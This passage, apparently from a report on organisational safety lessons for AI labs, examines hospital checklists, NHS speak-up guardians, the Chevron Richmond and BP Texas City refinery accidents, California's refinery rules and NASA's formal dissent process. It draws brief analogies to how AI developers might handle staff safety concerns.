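It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from the nurses' authority and how much from the checklist. Pronovost and colleagues did not evaluate the parts of the programme separately. They also lacked the resources to watch doctors insert catheters, so they could not report how often doctors followed the five steps. The units had also introduced a daily goals sheet and a wider effort to improve their safety culture. At the outset, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the organisers wrote to the chief executives, 43 stocked it on their carts. A better antiseptic can prevent infections without anyone challenging a doctor.

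An earlier trial at Johns Hopkins Hospital has the same limitation. Berenholtz and colleagues (2004) introduced five measures together in a surgical intensive care unit, only one of which gave nurses the power to stop an insertion. Pronovost has nonetheless argued that checklists must come with a change of culture. Infection Control Today (2010) reported his view that hospitals had to overcome a "culture of arrogance" and enable nurses to question doctors who did not follow the steps.

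*Explaining Michigan* (2011), by Dixon-Woods and others, later gave a fuller explanation. Drawing partly on the experience of the people who had run the programme, it proposed six mechanisms, most of them social. Units met often and wanted to keep up with one another. Their staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve themselves, and regular figures on infection rates put pressure on units that lagged behind. The organisers relied mainly on persuasion but occasionally threatened sanctions. On this account, the checklist was useful mostly because so many people had committed to following it.

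England then tried to repeat the result. More than 200 intensive care units joined Matching Michigan, a government-led programme that ran from 2009 to 2011 and used much the same steps. The adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the Michigan figure. But units that were still waiting to join had improved just as fast, so the results did not show that the programme caused the improvement.

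Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which took part in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practice, five built on earlier progress and eleven changed little. Many staff in those eleven thought they had already solved the problem under earlier government policies. In one unit, somebody had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they were meant to use the checklist during the insertion, and staff in just two consistently did so.

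Whether staff could object depended heavily on the senior doctors, called consultants in British hospitals. One junior doctor described inserting catheters with only a pair of gloves because a particular consultant did it that way and made life miserable for juniors who resisted. In another unit, nurses could order junior doctors to put on gowns and masks because the lead consultant openly supported the nurses. In the unit that changed most, the consultants had a senior nurse watch their insertions and encouraged the nurse to interrupt, so that junior staff could see that the rule applied to everyone. That unit's infection rate fell from a high level to zero.

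This suggests that a written right to object works best when the people it constrains visibly abide by it. It doesn't show that such a right is necessary, since other English units reached low rates in other ways. A lab could give its testers the power to delay a release. The first time they used it against a launch the chief executive cared about, they would learn whether the lab would respect it.

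### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many are simple checks, such as whether the team has the right patient and has given antibiotics in time. Others require conversation. Everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the anaesthetists and nurses go over their concerns. The checklist therefore sets a time when nurses are expected to speak, though no item gives anyone the power to stop the surgeon.

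Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Thousands of hospitals then took an interest in it. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. This allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, to compare results before and after hospitals introduced checklists across almost the whole province.

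| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| Compliance | Staff took all six of the safety measures that researchers tracked for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

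The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the eight hospitals. Its confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. The checklist may therefore have had a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to cut deaths by nearly half wherever a hospital adopts it.

One explanation is ritual compliance, in which staff complete a form without doing what it is meant to prompt. Ontario's hospitals measured their own compliance and the ministry published the figures, so they had a strong incentive to tick the boxes. The province did not require formal team training. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the hospitals' figures in remarks carried by The Hospitalist in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed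 it for only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams may be more likely to skip items when a patient is very ill.

The compliance figures in the table measure different things. In the study that found a large benefit, researchers tracked individual measures and found that staff still often left some out. In the study that found no significant benefit, hospitals reported near-perfect use. A figure that close to 100 percent may reflect how hospitals reported their compliance more than what staff did during surgery.

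The checklist may also never have worked as well as the first study suggested. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, without a control group, and people tend to perform better when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Results were the same whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the surgical teams knew about the project either way. At one hospital, staff already took all six measures for 94 percent of patients, and that share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The conversations the checklist requires may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but the fall may equally have had nothing to do with the checklist.

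In a response published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions and feared that the study would harm patients. Urbach and colleagues accepted that more team training or better monitoring might produce a larger effect. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that had found substantial benefits involved either training whole teams or using a much longer set of checklists, which covered care from before the operation until the patient went home.

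Ontario's experience suggests that teams can follow a rule requiring them to invite dissent without giving anyone a real chance to object. A nurse can read out the checklist item about concerns as the surgeon reaches for the scalpel, and the hospital can truthfully record that the team completed it. The same could happen at a lab that added "staff concerns discussed" to its release form.

### How formal channels keep worries out

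A checklist covers hazards that somebody has already identified. Staff also notice things that no list mentions, and much of this is soft intelligence, such as a hunch about a colleague. In *Making soft intelligence hard*, Martin, Aveling and colleagues (2018) investigated why so much of it fails to reach hospital leaders, even those who want to hear it.

Researchers studied three large teaching-hospital organisations in two wealthy countries. The first had commissioned the research after a serious case of harm to patients. Heads of department invited their staff by email, and the researchers interviewed everyone who replied and could arrange a time. They spoke in confidence by telephone to 57 leaders and senior managers and 108 frontline staff, including doctors, nurses, clerks and housekeepers.

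Leaders at all three sites said they welcomed concerns, however minor. Staff had many ways to raise them, including online incident reports, surveys and meetings to review deaths and complications. Yet people at every site believed that much relevant information never reached managers. Some reasons were familiar from earlier research, such as the effort and personal risk of speaking up and a sense that it was futile. Martin and colleagues concentrated on a less obvious reason, the formal channels themselves.

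When someone raised a worry, leaders tended to document it. One medical director said that a worried receptionist was now almost always told to fill out an incident report. Other leaders said they would write down the person's account, check that they had it right, interview the colleague concerned and try to establish the facts. They wanted to be fair to both sides, and a hospital that acted without evidence could face a lawsuit, a union dispute or a counterclaim of bullying.

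Staff knew this process would follow, and many tested their worry against it before they said anything. "What if my assumption was wrong?" one nurse asked. Another health worker had started to log a colleague's behaviour by date and time as proof. Two trainee doctors each noticed that the senior doctor in their clinic smelled of alcohol, and they discussed what to do for about three days before telling their programme director. People also feared what a report might do to the person they named. A nurse did not want to be responsible for someone losing their job, and a physician pointed out that an apparent lapse might have an innocent cause, such as a staff shortage.

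These fears were strongest when the information was hardest to back with data. Martin and colleagues call such information "forbidden knowledge", meaning that it is dangerous to know or to share. At NASA, managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the O-rings after he had raised it. Many of these hospital workers expected to be asked for data and kept quiet, so an inquiry would find no overruled objection in the files.

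The finding applies mainly to concerns about people. Staff were much more willing to report a wrong dose or faulty equipment, while a professor at one site said that concerns about personal behaviour would never come up on a safety round. A researcher's concern about an AI model looks more like a concern about equipment. But it can easily imply that a colleague designed a poor test or that a manager is rushing, and then the researcher has the same reasons to hesitate as the nurse.

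Martin and colleagues consider formal channels vital, but doubt that better forms or more encouragement will ever make them suitable for every kind of concern. They propose, among other remedies, separating gathering information from acting on it, so that people can mention a worry without starting an investigation. Some leaders already did this by being easy to talk to. One physician said regular coffee with the nurses had made difficult conversations easier. An administrator praised a manager who would look objectively at a half-formed concern and, if it held up, take it to senior people on the staff's behalf.

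The second remedy is to let colleagues sort out more problems among themselves and escalate those they can't resolve. But the interviews also showed that people who got used to handling problems locally could come to tolerate unacceptable conduct. At one site, staff talked about a colleague's competence for a long time before anyone took formal action, partly because they knew formal action could end a career.

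The interviews are better evidence of the problem than of the solution, because Martin and colleagues could not check what people actually did or whether the approachable leaders had safer wards. *How to be a very safe maternity unit*, which is based on observation of a single unit, offers some support for the solution. The unit tracked its results on an automated dashboard and also sought out what staff and patients had noticed, partly through training days at which staff identified hazards. One successful unit cannot prove that this combination causes safety, but it shows that a hospital can collect hard data and still pay attention to other information.

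### Psychological safety and the number of reported errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared drug error rates in a small number of hospital nursing units. She expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes, but their recorded error rates were higher. She concluded that these teams probably weren't making more errors but were more willing to report and discuss them.

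She later developed the concept of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or telling a superior that a plan looks wrong. The concept concerns what people expect to happen to them if they speak up, which no written procedure can fully control. Hospital staff can avoid even an excellent reporting form because they remember how a manager treated the last person who used it.

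Edmondson's result means that the number of reported errors is an unreliable measure of safety. Reports could fall because care has improved or because staff are more afraid to report errors, and a manager whose bonus depends on a low number has little reason to find out which. A lab that received no safety concerns from its staff in a year would face the same ambiguity. It would need another way to find out what people had noticed, such as the informal conversations that Martin and colleagues recommend.

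### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried to make speaking up safer by giving staff someone to raise concerns with. In a 2015 review, the lawyer Sir Robert Francis found that NHS culture did not always support workers who spoke up, and that patients and workers suffered as a result. On his recommendation, the NHS created Freedom to Speak Up Guardians and a National Guardian's Office to train and support them.

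More than 1,500 guardians now work in NHS organisations, private healthcare companies, hospices and national bodies, according to the National Guardian's Office's final *Annual Report* (2026). Workers can talk to a guardian in confidence about anything that gets in the way of good care. Guardians are meant to be independent of the managers involved, which matters most when other routes have failed or feel closed. The organisation is still responsible for acting on the concern, but the guardian supports the worker, presses for a timely response and makes sure the worker hears what happened. Guardians also look for things that discourage people from speaking up.

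Guardians received 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. Edmondson's finding is a reason to interpret this growth cautiously. It could reflect worse conditions, greater trust or wider knowledge that guardians exist. Between April and September 2025 they received 18,113 cases, about the same as a year earlier. About 42 percent involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, and 17 percent involved the safety or quality of patient care. In 2.6 percent of cases, workers indicated that they had suffered for speaking up.

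The office's own evidence suggests that guardians help, but it is incomplete. Of the workers who gave feedback in those six months, 74 percent said they would speak up again. But only 5,304 people answered, fewer than a third of the number of cases, and workers who had a bad experience may have been less likely to reply. Gowpen's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026), based on a survey of guardians, found that they felt privileged to do the work but that many did not get the support that policy recommends.

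The NHS Staff Survey also covers people who have never contacted a guardian. In 2025, 71.1 percent of staff felt safe to raise concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5 percent were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, 61.5 percent felt safe to speak up and 47.6 percent believed that their organisation would act. All four figures had fallen since 2024, and the combined score was the lowest in five years. The National Guardian's Office calls the difference between feeling safe and expecting a response the "action gap".

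The survey measures workers' expectations, which may sometimes be too pessimistic. A manager may fix a problem without telling the person who reported it, or investigate carefully and find that the worry was mistaken. Still, roughly one worker in seven seems to feel safe enough to speak up but doubts that it would do any good. A guardian can give these workers a way to raise concerns, but that helps them little if managers have no duty to weigh the concerns and explain their decisions.

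The national office closed on 30 June 2026. In July 2025 a review of patient safety by Penny Dash had recommended that healthcare organisations take over its responsibilities and that NHS England, the body that leads the health service, handle the related national work, and the government agreed. The guardians remain because the NHS Standard Contract still requires the role in 2026/27, as the National Guardian's Office confirmed in *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain* (2025).

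NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. NHS England now hosts the guardians' basic training, advises them and collects data from NHS trusts, which run the hospitals. Employers are solely responsible for ensuring that their guardians are properly trained, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, will check the trusts' arrangements. The public national register of guardians has closed. The national office's separate reviews of speaking up have also ended, though many people NHS England consulted felt that the reviews had not yet had their intended effect.

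The change leaves guardians without a separate national office to turn to when the problem is their own employer. Some people told NHS England that guardians might hesitate to seek advice from a body that is also a regulator. NHS England replied that it would keep this advice suitably separate from its formal role in receiving whistleblowers' disclosures. Experts quoted by the Health Service Journal (2026) warned that the plan would discourage staff from speaking up. The 2025 survey predates the closure, so it can't show whether they were right.

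## Chemical plants and refineries: inspection warnings and the right to stop work

Many oil and chemical companies give workers stop-work authority, the power to halt an operation. An NHS guardian can press managers for an answer but lacks this power. Everyone at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had stop-work authority on 6 August 2012, when about 40 employees gathered around a leaking pipe that afternoon. Some thought the unit should shut down, but nobody used the authority. The pipe burst, and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 people and then caught fire.

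Chevron's specialists had warned about such pipes for years, and the refinery's planners had refused to replace this one. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, examined the refusals and the response to the leak in its report *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

### Why one piece of pipe was so thin

The pipe carried light gas oil from the column where the refinery separates crude oil into its components. Nearly all crude oil contains sulfur, which reacts with the iron in steel at temperatures between 450°F and 1,000°F. This reaction, called sulfidation corrosion, gradually thins a pipe wall over a wide area. A pipe thinned this way can burst, whereas corrosion in one small spot tends to cause a leak there first. The oil at Richmond was at about 640°F, roughly the temperature at which it catches fire in air without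 a spark.

Carbon steel with less than 0.10 percent silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. Before the mid-1980s, pipe makers often worked to standards that set no minimum silicon content, so an old line can contain neighbouring pieces that corrode at very different rates. The 52-inch piece that burst at Richmond contained 0.01 percent silicon, and the elbow next to it contained 0.16 percent. The pipe wall was originally about a third of an inch thick. Near the rupture, it was about 40 percent thinner than a dime, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Board Tells Chevron to Check Refineries for Damage* (2013).

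Inspectors normally measure a line at a few fixed points and use the readings to estimate how long the whole line will last. On this line, they had measured fittings that contained plenty of silicon, so the readings were accurate but revealed little about the straight pieces in between. Chevron's metallurgists knew that the refinery could address this by measuring every component once or by replacing the line with steel containing 9 percent chromium, which corrodes about nine times more slowly than carbon steel.

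### Ten years of warnings

A refinery does major pipe work during a turnaround, a scheduled shutdown that comes about every five years. More than a year before each turnaround, managers at Richmond agreed on a Framing Document that set out which jobs qualified. A Core Team then checked each request against the document, and requests that failed never reached the managers who set priorities. The purpose was to limit the work to what had to be done during the shutdown, which is sensible because a unit earns nothing while it is closed.

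| Date | Warning or request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An inspector finds corrosion in the piece that later burst, and asks for better piping at the 2007 turnaround | The Core Team refuses, because the inspection database shows enough thickness |
| February 2006 | Specialists ask for sensors to check the entire line for thin sections | The unit's manager agrees, but staff fit sensors to only a small part of the line, and the data prove unreliable |
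| September 2009 | Chevron's metallurgists advise refineries to inspect every component of high-risk lines | Reliability staff at Richmond consider the work unfunded and ask for a new pipe instead |
| Before the 2011 turnaround | Materials staff and a separate technical review both recommend better steel | The Core Team refuses, because no data show that the pipe will fail within five years |
| March 2012 | Chevron's company-wide reliability expert finds that Richmond is not following the 2009 advice | The expert tells inspection and reliability staff but does not meet senior refinery managers |

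The 2002 finding was overlooked because of a record-keeping rule. The corroded piece was not an official measuring point, so Chevron's guidelines required the inspector to record the result in a file of notes rather than the database. The Core Team relied on the database, and nobody measured the piece again.

The planners' standard of evidence was also circular, like the one Columbia's engineers had faced. They wanted measurements showing that a pipe was thin, but the point of inspecting every component was to get those measurements. In 2010, Richmond staff asked to inspect every component of certain pipes in another unit during its turnaround. The planners refused, saying staff could do this while the unit was running. But the refinery's database classed any pipe above 450°F as too hot to inspect safely during operation, and sulfidation begins at about that temperature.

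The refinery also lowered a threshold that might have triggered a review. In 2011 inspectors forecast that the pipe would become thinner than its alert level of 0.14 inch before the next turnaround, in 2016. A design engineer had calculated that a short section near a pump needed only 0.036 inch to bear the structural load. The inspector thought the figure applied to the whole line, and the refinery lowered the alert level to 0.10 inch, which was below the forecast thickness. Chevron did not require several people to review such a change, and the engineer and the inspector never met to discuss the result.

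Staff could appeal informally to the unit's manager, but those who had asked for the new pipe never did. The CSB noted that inspectors and metallurgists were not used to having to persuade managers. Chevron also had not made any senior manager responsible for ensuring that the refinery followed the 2009 advice. Each refusal was consistent with the Framing Document, and nobody with the authority to make an exception had to decide whether the metallurgists were right.

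The planners' caution looks more reasonable given what Chevron found after the fire. It inspected 4,600 components in the unit and found four that were corroding faster than the adjacent piping, or about one in 1,150. A planner who guessed that any given piece was sound would nearly always have been right. But each of those four might eventually have burst too, and the refinery couldn't tell which they were without checking them all. The Framing Document in effect used known thinning as its test, but it would have been more useful to check whether anyone had measured the pipe.

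Chevron has since built a database of turnaround requests, which shows who made each decision and notifies the person who asked. Staff can seek further review of a refusal, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017). A second *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017) relied on a company presentation in accepting Chevron's new system for putting its specialists' advice into practice. Neither document covers how often staff appeal or win. Other people can now see the refusals, which may be the more important change because the old appeal route depended entirely on the person whose request had failed.

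### The afternoon of the leak

At about 3:50 p.m. an operator on a routine round found a puddle and saw oil dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet up, at about 40 drops a minute. No valve could isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit, so stopping the flow meant shutting the unit down, which takes hours. The operator's supervisor and the shift leader thought the leak was serious, but not serious enough to justify a shutdown, and they called the refinery's fire department.

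Two inspectors told the group that sulfidation was thinning the pipe, but that data from as recently as two months earlier indicated it would last until 2016. The others therefore suspected a local fault, such as a support rubbing against the pipe, and considered clamping the pipe. The misleading measurements that had kept the pipe in service also made the leak look minor.

The group decided to strip off the insulation to find the hole. Firefighters pulled at it from the ground with a hooked pole but gave up when the pipe itself moved. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it and began cutting away the metal cover. They carried on when white vapour emerged, and then oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Colleagues put out the flames and the two came down, but the unit kept running while firefighters knocked off more insulation with hoses. Managers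 ordered a shutdown only when oil began spraying from the pipe.

The vapour ignited at 6:33 p.m., about two minutes after the pipe burst. Eighteen of the 19 people in the cloud had just escaped. The other, a firefighter in protective clothing inside a fire engine, got out through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

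### Why nobody used the authority to stop

Chevron's policy gave every individual the responsibility and the authority to stop unsafe work. Several people told investigators that they had felt uneasy, and some had recommended a shutdown, but they treated the decision as someone else's. One gave an opinion, then walked away and left the decision to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to rethink the job. A manager replied that this was an emergency, and the worker dropped the suggestion, not wanting to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

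Workers at Richmond did use their authority to stop work for more ordinary dangers, such as a colleague who skipped a step or wore the wrong protective equipment. In those cases they could point to a rule that both people knew, as Michigan's nurses could. Chevron had no written procedure for responding to leaks, so anyone who insisted on a shutdown on 6 August would have had to argue that the inspectors' forecast was unreliable, that the managers present had misjudged the danger, and that a drip justified closing the unit that did the refinery's first stage of processing.

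Some firefighters also believed the oil was at about 130°F, roughly 500 degrees below its actual temperature. The CSB concluded that some of them would probably have objected to working on the pipe so aggressively if they had known how hot it was.

Surveys at the refinery had already shown that people were reluctant to stop work. In 2008, 95 percent of operators and mechanics wanted a workplace where they would stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 percent said they would. By 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get a person in trouble had risen from 7 to 12 percent. Among managers and engineers, the share willing to stop anyone at any time fell from 77 to 64 percent. The CSB described both changes as statistically significant, but the second is less certain because only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008. A simple comparison of the two years gives about a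 one-in-nine probability of a difference that large arising by chance.

Staff had also seen colleagues raise serious safety concerns about a leaking jet-fuel pipe in April 2010, and the unit still ran for another two days, until the leak became much worse. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that after the 2012 fire, state inspectors found nine temporary clamps and fittings on leaking equipment, some of which had gone up to seven years without permanent repair. The CSB called this tolerance of leaks "normalization of deviance," Vaughan's term.

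The CSB concluded that a company should not count stop-work authority as a safeguard against major process accidents. A worker has to use it in the middle of a job, often against a supervisor's instructions, when idle contractors and equipment are costing money. The CSB had listed similar weaknesses after a 1999 fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California. The CSB preferred criteria written in advance, so that people at the scene only have to decide whether a leak meets them. Chevron has since adopted a leak protocol that would require a shutdown in a case like this one.

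That is a good remedy for leaks, but workers would still need the authority to stop work for hazards that no protocol covers, where they have the least to point to in order to justify stopping. If an AI lab told all its staff that they could pause a training run, they would probably use that power to enforce known rules long before anyone used it on a hunch.

### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). According to Brazier's (2007) account of the CSB's findings, the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries gave BP a misleading picture of the danger.

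Refineries distinguish personal safety, which covers falls, vehicle accidents and similar injuries, from process safety, which means keeping hazardous materials contained and under control. The injury rate measures personal safety far better than process safety. Minor injuries are common enough for a manager to see within months whether a campaign about ladders has worked, but explosions are so rare that a plant can become more dangerous for years without affecting the injury rate. Understanding Society's *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019) summarizes the CSB report as finding that BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety, and that the refinery did not encourage people to report bad news.

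Audits contained information about process hazards, but BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" them, the CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said in remarks carried by Claims Journal (2007). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It had made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had had fatal accidents since 1985, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The reassuring injury rate therefore affected outside scrutiny as well as BP's own attention.

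At the CSB's urging, BP also set up and paid for an independent inquiry, the Baker Panel, whose 11 members looked at all five of its US refineries. In January 2007 the panel reported "material deficiencies" in the refineries' safety and called on BP's corporate board to monitor safety closely. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* notes that BP had not asked the panel to determine the root causes of the explosion. The panel's findings still suggest that the weaknesses were not limited to one badly run plant.

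Better measurements are only a partial answer. By 2012 Chevron was tracking 26 indicators of process safety, including overdue inspections and temporary leak repairs. Managers at Richmond reviewed them every week, and the results counted in their performance reviews. None of the 26 recorded whether the refinery was following its metallurgists' advice, so managers could not tell from them that the most relevant safety work had not been done. An AI lab that reports how many of its planned tests it has completed could be misled in the same way.

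### Should rules bind managers?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied industrial disasters, argues that companies should have firm rules for managers as well as for workers, because cost pressure sways case-by-case judgements about risk. A manager deciding whether to close a unit knows roughly what the closure will cost this week, but the accident it might prevent may never happen, so the manager can usually find a reason to keep the unit running. A fixed rule removes that choice and protects managers who would rather be cautious.

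The response to the Richmond leak supports Hopkins's argument. For more than two hours, experienced people judged each new sign of danger separately, and each time decided to continue. The turnaround decisions are harder to explain with his argument, because the Framing Document was a firm rule and the Core Team applied it strictly. Concern about cost had already shaped the rule, which aimed to limit work during a shutdown. The criteria also narrowed between 2007 and 2011, from work that would keep equipment sound for ten years to work that covered only the five years until the next turnaround.

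The two rules produce opposite results when people are unsure. Under the Framing Document, a pipe stayed in service unless someone could show that it was too thin. Under Chevron's new protocol, uncertainty about a leak like the one in 2012 leads to a shutdown. Hopkins's case for rules is therefore strongest when they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep operating. A rule that places it on the person giving the warning may be worse than no rule, because a manager who was free to decide could have listened to the metallurgists.

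Critics of fixed rules reply that such rules lag behind hazards. Chevron led the work on the oil industry's main guide to sulfidation, which appeared in 2009. The guide explained that individual components could corrode much faster than their neighbours but did not require refineries to inspect every component, so a refinery could comply with it and still miss the one that burst.

In 2013 the CSB's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, recommended a different system, the safety case, in which a company must satisfy a regulator that it has reduced its risks as far as reasonably practicable. Under the existing rules, he said, companies had "a default right to operate" and faced penalties mainly after something went wrong, according to ISHN's *CSB wants big changes in California's refinery industry regulations* (2013). A safety case can deal with new hazards more quickly because the company must look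 for them itself. But "reasonably practicable" is partly a judgement about cost, which worries Hopkins, so the system depends on a regulator with the expertise to challenge the company. California's regulator could not afford a well-staffed team of inspectors, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

### California's 2017 refinery regulation

California's new refinery rules, the state Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, took effect on 1 October 2017. They set fixed duties and also require companies to look for hazards themselves. Several provisions address what went wrong at Richmond.

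Before letting employees near a leak, a refinery must isolate the equipment or shut down and depressurise the process, unless it has already defined conditions for handling leaks that are at least as safe. Teams must also review how corrosion and other processes could damage each unit, using the refinery's own measurements and experience from across the industry. The employer can reject a team's recommendation only by showing in writing that the analysis contains material factual errors, or that the recommendation is irrelevant to process safety or infeasible. Cost alone doesn't make a recommendation infeasible. Team members can comment on a rejection, and the employer must record its final decision. Missing data about a particular pipe is not a permitted reason for rejection, so the burden of proof is nearly the reverse of the one in the Framing Document.

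Workers and their representatives take part in these reviews, and the stop-work procedures divide the authority in three:

- Any worker, including a contractor's employee, can refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any worker can recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, and the employer must document the recommendation.
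- The operator in charge can order the shutdown.

This regulation is narrower than Chevron's policy, which in principle let anyone stop any work. It also falls short of the CSB's proposal to let workers and their representatives stop work until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator stepped in. But it may be easier to use. Under the regulation, the worker who said the Richmond unit should shut down and then walked away would have made a formal recommendation to a named person with the power to act on it.

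Workers can also report hazards anonymously, a protection that California later extended to staff at large AI developers. The refinery must reply to written hazard reports within 30 days, and must promptly correct hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. The deadline means that refinery managers cannot simply ignore a report, whereas many NHS staff expect theirs to be ignored. But the regulation does not require the reply to give reasons. Managers can therefore dismiss a lone inspector's warning more easily than a review team's advice, which they can reject only on the listed grounds.

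The evidence that the regulation has made refineries safer is weak. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) mentions "significant improvements in safety performance" at the state's refineries, but gives no figures and adds that significant upsets continue. The state also requires refineries to publish process-safety indicators every year. In March 2026 the CSB accepted this as satisfying one of its recommendations, according to Messer's *Board Action Report* (2026), but it was checking that the reporting system existed, not whether accidents had fallen. Because California has only 11 refineries and major accidents are rare, a few years without one would not prove much. A study of smaller releases and of how managers answered hazard reports could show more.

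The regulation applies to petroleum refineries. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, has already had to evaluate a petition calling for urgent action to cover refineries that make renewable fuels.

The industry thought the rules went too far. In 2019 the Western States Petroleum Association sued in state and federal court, arguing among other things that the regulation was unclear and that its worker participation provisions conflicted with federal labour law. To settle the cases, the state proposed amendments in November 2025. These would narrow some definitions, let reviews go ahead if a union fails to name a representative after due notice, and state explicitly that employers need not accept employee representatives' recommendations. They would not change the stop-work procedures or the 30-day deadline. Public comment closed on 15 January 2026, according to the California Department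 of Industrial Relations.

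## Written procedures for technical dissent at NASA and the US nuclear regulator

California's refinery rules make employers record why they reject a safety team's advice. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, go further. Both have written dissent procedures for recording a technical disagreement and having someone other than the original decision-maker decide it. NASA's arrangements faced a hard test in 2024, when a new spacecraft developed faults with two astronauts aboard. The NRC has surveyed people who used its procedures, and many said they had suffered for it.

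### Independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an engineering authority that would control NASA's technical requirements and all waivers of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard centre, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explain that the agency first tried a system of warrant holders modelled on the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It then moved towards Goddard's existing arrangement, in which engineers and safety staff reported through chains of command separate from the project's.

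NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. Each derives its power from the Administrator, who heads the agency. Their representatives work alongside project teams, but the projects do not pay for them. They also rule on requests to waive technical standards. Under this system, Lawrence Mulloy would probably have needed the agreement of someone outside the booster project to keep waiving the launch constraint on Challenger's O-rings.

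The project manager still has final responsibility for a project's safety and success, so a technical authority checks the manager but does not replace them. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief in 2024, thought this check made a large difference. In remarks reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*, he said programme managers at the time of the shuttle accidents had "near unilateral" power, and that nobody with comparable authority could tell them to wait.

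### How a NASA engineer files a dissent

A NASA team member who considers a decision has three choices, according to the training slides in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007). The person can agree with it, back it fully despite disagreeing, or challenge it by raising a Dissenting Opinion. The agency renamed this last step Formal Dissent in 2020, but it works in much the same way:

1. The dissenter asks for the objection to go through the formal process.
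2. Both sides write a joint memo that defines the issue, lists the facts they agree on and gives each side's position, reasons and recommendation. In an emergency they can present this orally.
3. They take it to the next level of management together, and also notify the level above that.
4. The manager decides, and the written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator.

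Notifying a second level of management addresses a failure in the Challenger case, where Mulloy treated the O-ring argument as a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. If this process had existed and someone had used it that night, Level II would have had to hear the argument and Level I would have known about it.

The process would have helped Roger Boisjoly less with the quality of his evidence. NASA's governance directive (2023) requires a dissent to rest on a clear and sound rationale, "not on vague or unyielding opposition". A manager could have called Boisjoly's remark that the cold was "away from goodness" vague. At Goddard, however, the technical authority must make sure that the necessary data are collected, so an engineer like Rodney Rocha, who wanted images of Columbia's wing, would have had a senior ally in asking for them.

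A manager can also go ahead while a dissent is pending. The training slides call this proceeding "at risk", and the manager only has to inform the next level of authority first. This is sensible for a reversible design choice, but an appeal against a launch is of little use after liftoff. For extreme cases, NASA's safety chief has a separate power to suspend any operation.

The middle option, disagreeing but supporting the decision, is probably the one people choose most often. The 2007 trainers wanted this, and told staff that a Dissenting Opinion was "a big deal" and not for someone who would have done things differently but could live with the result. Hyde and colleagues call disputes that drag on "churn". They say the most common kind arises when a programme has accepted a risk, people still strongly disagree, and nobody files a dissent to force a resolution.

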